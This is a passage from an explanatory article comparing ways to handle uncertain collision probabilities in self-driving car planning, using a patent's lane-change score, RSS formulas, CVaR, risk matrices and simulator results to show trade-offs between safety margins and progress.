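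Suppose engineers think that the true probability of each collision may be up to three times the value in the patent's table. A cautious planner can calculate the score with the tripled probabilities and make the move only if the score still exceeds the threshold. The total of the four collision penalties rises from 6.5 to 19.5, which raises the risk cost from 8 to 21 and lowers the score from 22 to 9. This is below the threshold of 10, so the car stays behind the truck.

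This calculation assumes that all four probabilities are too low at once. A sensor fault could cause that, but independent errors probably wouldn't. Engineers can therefore limit how many rows the calculation assumes are wrong together.

| Rows that may be wrong together | Worst combination | Risk cost | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vehicle from behind | 14 | 16 | Move |
| 2 | The same and oncoming vehicle | 18 | 12 | Move |
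| 3 | The same and pedestrian | 20 | 10 | Stay |
| 4 | All four | 21 | 9 | Stay |

The planner needs a limit on how large each error could be, but not the probability of each error. The choice of limit can decide whether the car moves, since it would still move if the factor for all four rows were below about 2.85. The drawback of the rule is that the car gives up the move even when the original estimates were correct.

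Driving records can supply the upper end of the range. After 30,000 lane changes without a collision, the rule of three puts the probability of any collision below 0.01%. In the worst case, where every collision is with a pedestrian, the penalty would be 10 and the score would still be 18.5, so the car could move.

The range also has to cover the lane the car is leaving. If waiting behind the truck has a collision penalty of 3, and the same sensor fault could triple it to 9, the move adds only 12 to the risk and the score is 18. A planner that used the worst case only for the new lane would be biased towards staying behind the truck, however dangerous that was.

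### Distributionally robust planning

The general form of this rule uses a set of whole probability distributions instead of a range for each probability. *Learn-To-Propagate* (2026) describes it as optimising against the worst distribution in a set of plausible ones, which researchers call an ambiguity set. For the patent's decision, the rule would be

worst-case score = expected benefit − the largest expected loss under any distribution in the set

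A planner usually applies the set to positions. One common type contains every distribution with a given mean and variance, whatever its shape. Take the earlier example of the truck 1.12 metres away, where a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.30 metres gave a collision probability of 0.01%. If engineers trust the mean and the spread but not the shape, the worst case is

P = 1 / (1 + k²)

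where k is the gap in standard deviations. Here k is about 3.7, so the worst-case probability is 6.7%. Lowering it to 0.01% would take a gap of 100 standard deviations, or 30 metres, which no lane change can provide.

Another type, the Wasserstein set, contains every distribution that can be made from the predicted one by moving probability no more than a chosen distance on average. Allowing an average movement of one millimetre raises the worst-case probability for the truck from 0.01% to about 0.4%, which is enough to keep the car in its lane. The increase is this large because, in the worst distribution, all the movement is concentrated on the few cases that were already nearly collisions.

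Ham and Ahn (2025), in *DRO-EDL-MPC*, object that existing planners use hand-tuned sizes for the set, which can make a car overcautious even when it sees an obstacle clearly. The method in *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026) becomes less conservative as the number of recorded samples grows. Those samples justify a smaller margin only if they come from conditions like those the car now faces.

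### Limits on probability

A chance constraint sets a fixed limit on the probability of a collision. It doesn't require assigning magnitudes to collisions, so engineers don't have to decide whether hitting a pedestrian is 20 times as bad as being hit by the truck. But it also treats a scrape the same as a fatal collision.

The patent's four collision probabilities add up to 0.051%, so the lane change would be allowed under a limit of 0.1%. It would still be allowed if the probability of hitting the pedestrian rose from 0.001% to almost 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. Under the patent's own rule, a probability that high would add a penalty of 50 and keep the car in its lane.

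Engineers can set a separate limit for each event, such as 0.2% for the truck and 0.01% for the pedestrian. These limits differ by a factor of 20, as the patent's magnitudes do, so they still depend on a judgement about severity.

The car can lose a lot of progress, because it must reject a plan at 0.11% however useful the plan is. If every option exceeds the limit, including staying put, the rule provides no way to choose between them. The estimated probability also matters as much as before. *U-OBCA* (2026) allows for doubt about that estimate by combining a chance constraint with a Wasserstein set. With the one-millimetre set above, the lane change would fail any limit below about 0.4%.

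### Tail measures

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst fraction of outcomes. If that fraction is 1%, a planner looks at the worst 1 in 100 outcomes and averages their losses. For a loss L and a tail fraction α, the formula is

CVaR = the minimum over z of z + E[max(L − z, 0)] / α

*Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) relates this to the chance constraint, which limits only the value at risk, the loss at the edge of the tail. CVaR also depends on how bad the outcomes beyond that edge are.

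Now suppose there is a single bad event with probability p and magnitude m, and no loss otherwise. For any z between 0 and m, the expression is z + p(m − z) / α. If p is smaller than α, this rises with z, so the minimum is at z = 0 and

CVaR = p × m / α

The rare event's magnitude is then still multiplied by its doubtful probability. The results below use a 1% tail and the pedestrian's magnitude of 100,000.

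| Probability | Risk penalty | Value at risk | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

If the software states a probability of 0.001% and the true one is 0.01%, CVaR is ten times too low, just like the penalty. For probabilities below 1%, using CVaR here has the same effect as multiplying the magnitude by 100. The pedestrian row alone would then contribute 100 against a benefit of 30, so the car would never change lanes unless engineers rescaled the benefit too.

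CVaR is more useful for losses that vary continuously, such as how close the car comes to something. With Gaussian errors and a standard deviation of 0.30 metres, a 1% chance constraint requires a gap of 0.70 metres. Requiring the average of the worst 1% of gaps to stay above zero raises this to 0.80 metres. But if the software reports half the true standard deviation, the required gap falls to 0.40 metres and the true collision probability is about 9%. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) therefore uses conformal prediction to correct a planned path's CVaR, rather than accepting it as proof of safety.

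A planner can also add a weighted CVaR term to its cost function, but the effect of the weight may be hard to predict. *Risk Control of Traffic Flow Through Chance Constraints and Large Deviation Approximation* (2026) simulated traffic control with a limit on how much speeds could vary along a road. Changing the weight by about 1% moved the chance of breaking that limit from 0.54% to 99.99%. A chance constraint with a target of 0.5% achieved 0.61%. The simulation involved traffic flow rather than collisions, but it illustrates an advantage of stating the acceptable probability directly.

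### A test with an unfamiliar obstacle

Ham and Ahn compared several of these rules in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A car had to drive around one stationary obstacle and reach its destination. They had trained the network that locates obstacles only on cars. The obstacle was a car in the familiar case and a motorcycle in the unfamiliar case, for which they also mounted the laser scanner at a different height. They ran each rule 100 times per case. The distance is the car's closest approach to the obstacle's estimated centre in successful runs.

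| Rule | Familiar: reached goal | Familiar: distance | Unfamiliar: reached goal | Unfamiliar: collided | Unfamiliar: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best estimate | 100% | 2.6 m | 0% | 100% | none |
| CVaR with a 10% tail | 93% | 5.5 m | 72% | 28% | 6.8 m |
| CVaR with a fixed Wasserstein set | 29% | 7.7 m | 65% | 2% | 11.4 m |
| CVaR with an adaptive set | 100% | 5.0 m | 95% | 2% | 8.0 m |

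The car never collided under any rule in the familiar case, so the extra distance showed no safety benefit there. With the motorcycle, plain CVaR prevented most but not all collisions, because it averaged the worst outcomes of a predicted distribution that was wrong. The fixed set almost eliminated collisions, but the car neither collided nor arrived in 71% of familiar runs and 33% of unfamiliar ones. Ham and Ahn attribute its failures partly to an approximation in the calculation, so another version of the rule might do better.

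The adaptive set did best overall. It grows or shrinks with the network's estimate of how uncertain the obstacle's position is. Even so, in the familiar case the car kept almost twice as far from the obstacle as the single-estimate version did. The method also depends on the network giving high uncertainty for unfamiliar objects, which it did for a motorcycle but might not do for every strange object. Nothing but the car moved in the test, so it doesn't show how well any of these rules would work around other drivers.

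### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A planner can avoid calculating a collision probability by keeping a distance that is safe under fixed assumptions. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed such rules at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). As Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains, the aim is a mathematical proof that a car following the rules avoids collisions. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum gap is

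d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front. The formula imagines that the front car brakes at up to B, while the car behind accelerates at up to a during its response time ρ and then brakes at b or harder.

Intel's *Parameter Discussion* suggests a response time of 1 second for a self-driving car, an acceleration of 3.5 m/s², and braking rates of 4 m/s² for b and 8 m/s² for B. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, the gap is

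d = 13.9 + 1.75 + 37.8 − 12.1 ≈ 41 metres

The formula contains no probability, but each assumption is an estimate of what the cars can or will do.

| Change to the assumptions | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 41 m |
| No acceleration during the response time | 26 m |
| Response time of 2 seconds | 77 m |
| Front car can brake at 12 m/s² | 45 m |
| Car behind can brake only at 2 m/s² | 79 m |
| Neither car can brake harder than 2 m/s² | 43 m |

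Intel notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s². If the front car brakes harder than the formula assumes, the proof no longer applies. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that assuming unlimited braking would mean treating every moving car ahead as stationary. They want regulators to set the values.

The sideways rule matters more for the patent's lane change. In Intel's example, a car 2 metres wide in the middle of a 3-metre lane has half a metre on each side. Two cars can pass without breaking the rule only if neither could cross that half metre during a 2-second response and the braking that follows. Intel therefore suggests a maximum sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s², at which a car would move exactly half a metre in that time. Intel based this figure on the width of the lane, not on measurements of how sharply trucks swerve. In effect, RSS replaces the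 patent's 0.01% for the truck with an assumption that the truck won't accelerate sideways at more than 0.2 m/s².

RSS can also take up a lot of road space. Intel gives the usual gap at 50 km/h in Germany as 25 metres. With cars 4.5 metres long, a lane could carry about 1,700 cars an hour at that gap and about 1,100 at 41 metres. *SEIDM* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a model of how cars follow one another, where shortening the spacing from 103 to 76 metres increased traffic by about a third but made braking more abrupt. *ScenePilot* (2026) points out that RSS can require more distance than a car needs to avoid a collision, because it assumes a slow response followed by gentle braking.

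### Fixed and adapted limits on snow

Road conditions vary, which makes it hard to choose one set of values. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) concludes that this variability makes it difficult to guarantee safety with RSS and still leave the car enough freedom to drive. In *VLM-CASE*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used the CARLA simulator to compare three controllers for a car following another that suddenly braked to a stop: one without safety limits, one with RSS-based limits for a dry road, and one that adapted those limits to the conditions. Each figure is the share of 18 runs in which the car stayed in its lane and stopped safely.

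| Conditions | No safety limits | Fixed limits | Adapted limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, clear day | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wet road, heavy rain at night | 50% | 94% | 100% |
| Snow, clear night | 6% | 50% | 100% |

With the fixed limits, the car usually left enough room to stop. It failed on snow because it assumed dry-road grip, so it braked and steered too hard and slid out of its lane. The 18 runs cover only six combinations of map and speed, each repeated three times, so they provide less evidence than 18 independent trials would.

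The adapted limits reduced progress. When the car drove alone, its average speed was 59 km/h on a dry road and 44 km/h on snow. Yang and colleagues call the reduction modest, but they compare the 44 km/h with an average of 49 km/h for the other controllers, which completed only the runs with the lowest target speeds. In a separate test behind a car at constant speed, the average gap doubled from 24 metres on a clear day to 48 metres on an unlit night. Every controller completed all of those runs, so the test showed no benefit from the wider gap.

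The adapted limits depend on a vision-language model that labels the road in a camera image as dry, wet or snowy, and also labels the weather and the light. After training on images from the same simulator, it got every label right in 98.3% of test images, compared with 42.5% before training. Real roads have more than three surface conditions, and a wrong label would put the wrong grip into the formula. The model updates the labels only every two seconds, during which a car at 90 km/h travels 50 metres.

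### Coarse categories

A risk matrix sorts probabilities and severities into a few levels and combines the levels into a rating. If nobody can tell 0.01% from 0.03%, it may seem more honest to call both "medium". Most small errors don't change the rating, because they don't move an event to another level. But Cox showed in 2008 that risk matrices can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one.

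The patent's table provides an example. Suppose a probability is level 1 if it is below 0.005%, level 2 if it is between 0.005% and 0.05%, and level 3 if it is higher. Suppose also that a magnitude is level 1 if it is below 1,000, level 2 if it is between 1,000 and 15,000, and level 3 if it is higher. The rating is the product of the two levels.

| Bad event | Probability level | Magnitude level | Rating | Actual penalty |
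|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming vehicle | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Vehicle from behind | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Truck | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Missed turn, when the car has to turn | 3 | 1 | 3 | 50 |

The missed turn has by far the largest penalty but shares the lowest rating. Of the ten possible pairs of events, the matrix ranks three correctly and five incorrectly, and ties two. Other boundaries would do better, but choosing them well requires the numbers that the matrix was supposed to replace.

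Risk matrices do worst when severe events are rare and mild ones are common. The management blog Eight to Late (2009) explains Cox's result that ranking risks at random can then work better than using the matrix, and notes that such mixtures are common. Driving is an example, since missed turns are frequent and fatal crashes are rare. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) reviews this and other flaws but acknowledges the appeal of matrices when data are scarce. Matrices can help engineers decide which hazards to study first. In a moving car, a matrix would need a cutoff for acceptable ratings, and a low cutoff would block harmless moves along with dangerous ones.

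### When safety margins add up

The argument for caution is that one mistake is much worse than the other. A car that wrongly stays behind the truck has a worse view of the traffic light for a few seconds and can then change its plan, whereas wrongly pulling out may kill someone. A cautious rule also offsets the planner's tendency to choose plans whose risk it has underestimated.

Margins become a problem when several people add them without knowing about each other's. Suppose the perception, prediction and planning teams each raise the collision probabilities by half. Together, the three increases multiply the probabilities by almost 3.4. The patent's score then falls to about 6.6, and the car stays in its lane even though none of the teams decided that the lane change was too dangerous.

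The patent's threshold of 10 already provides a margin for error. When all four collision probabilities are three times too low, the score is 9, which is still positive, so the expected benefit exceeds the risk cost. The car stays in place only because the score must exceed 10. With a threshold of zero, the worst-case rule would allow the move unless the probabilities were more than 4.4 times too low.

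Extra margin doesn't always add safety either. In the two less crowded scenes of the corridor experiment by Serfling and colleagues, exaggerating the uncertainty of the pedestrians' paths while understating that of the robot's position made trips more than a third longer than understating both. About 99% of runs succeeded either way. In the busier of the two scenes, the share of time in contact with pedestrians fell from 3.1% to 2.5%, but the average trip lengthened from 46 to 63 seconds. Multiplying the averages gives about 1.5 seconds of contact per trip in both cases, so the share fell because the trip was longer.

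Besides freezing and probability dilution, large margins can create hazards for people nearby. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that overly defensive driving confuses human drivers and blocks traffic. Other drivers may also merge into a 41-metre gap, and the self-driving car must then slow down to restore it.

A margin on one risk can also push the car towards another. In the earlier example, hard braking had to lower the chance of hitting a pedestrian by 0.2 percentage points to justify the risk of a rear-end collision. If engineers triple only the probability of hitting the pedestrian, the car will brake hard for an estimated reduction of 0.07 points. Tripling the rear-end probability as well returns the break-even point to 0.2.
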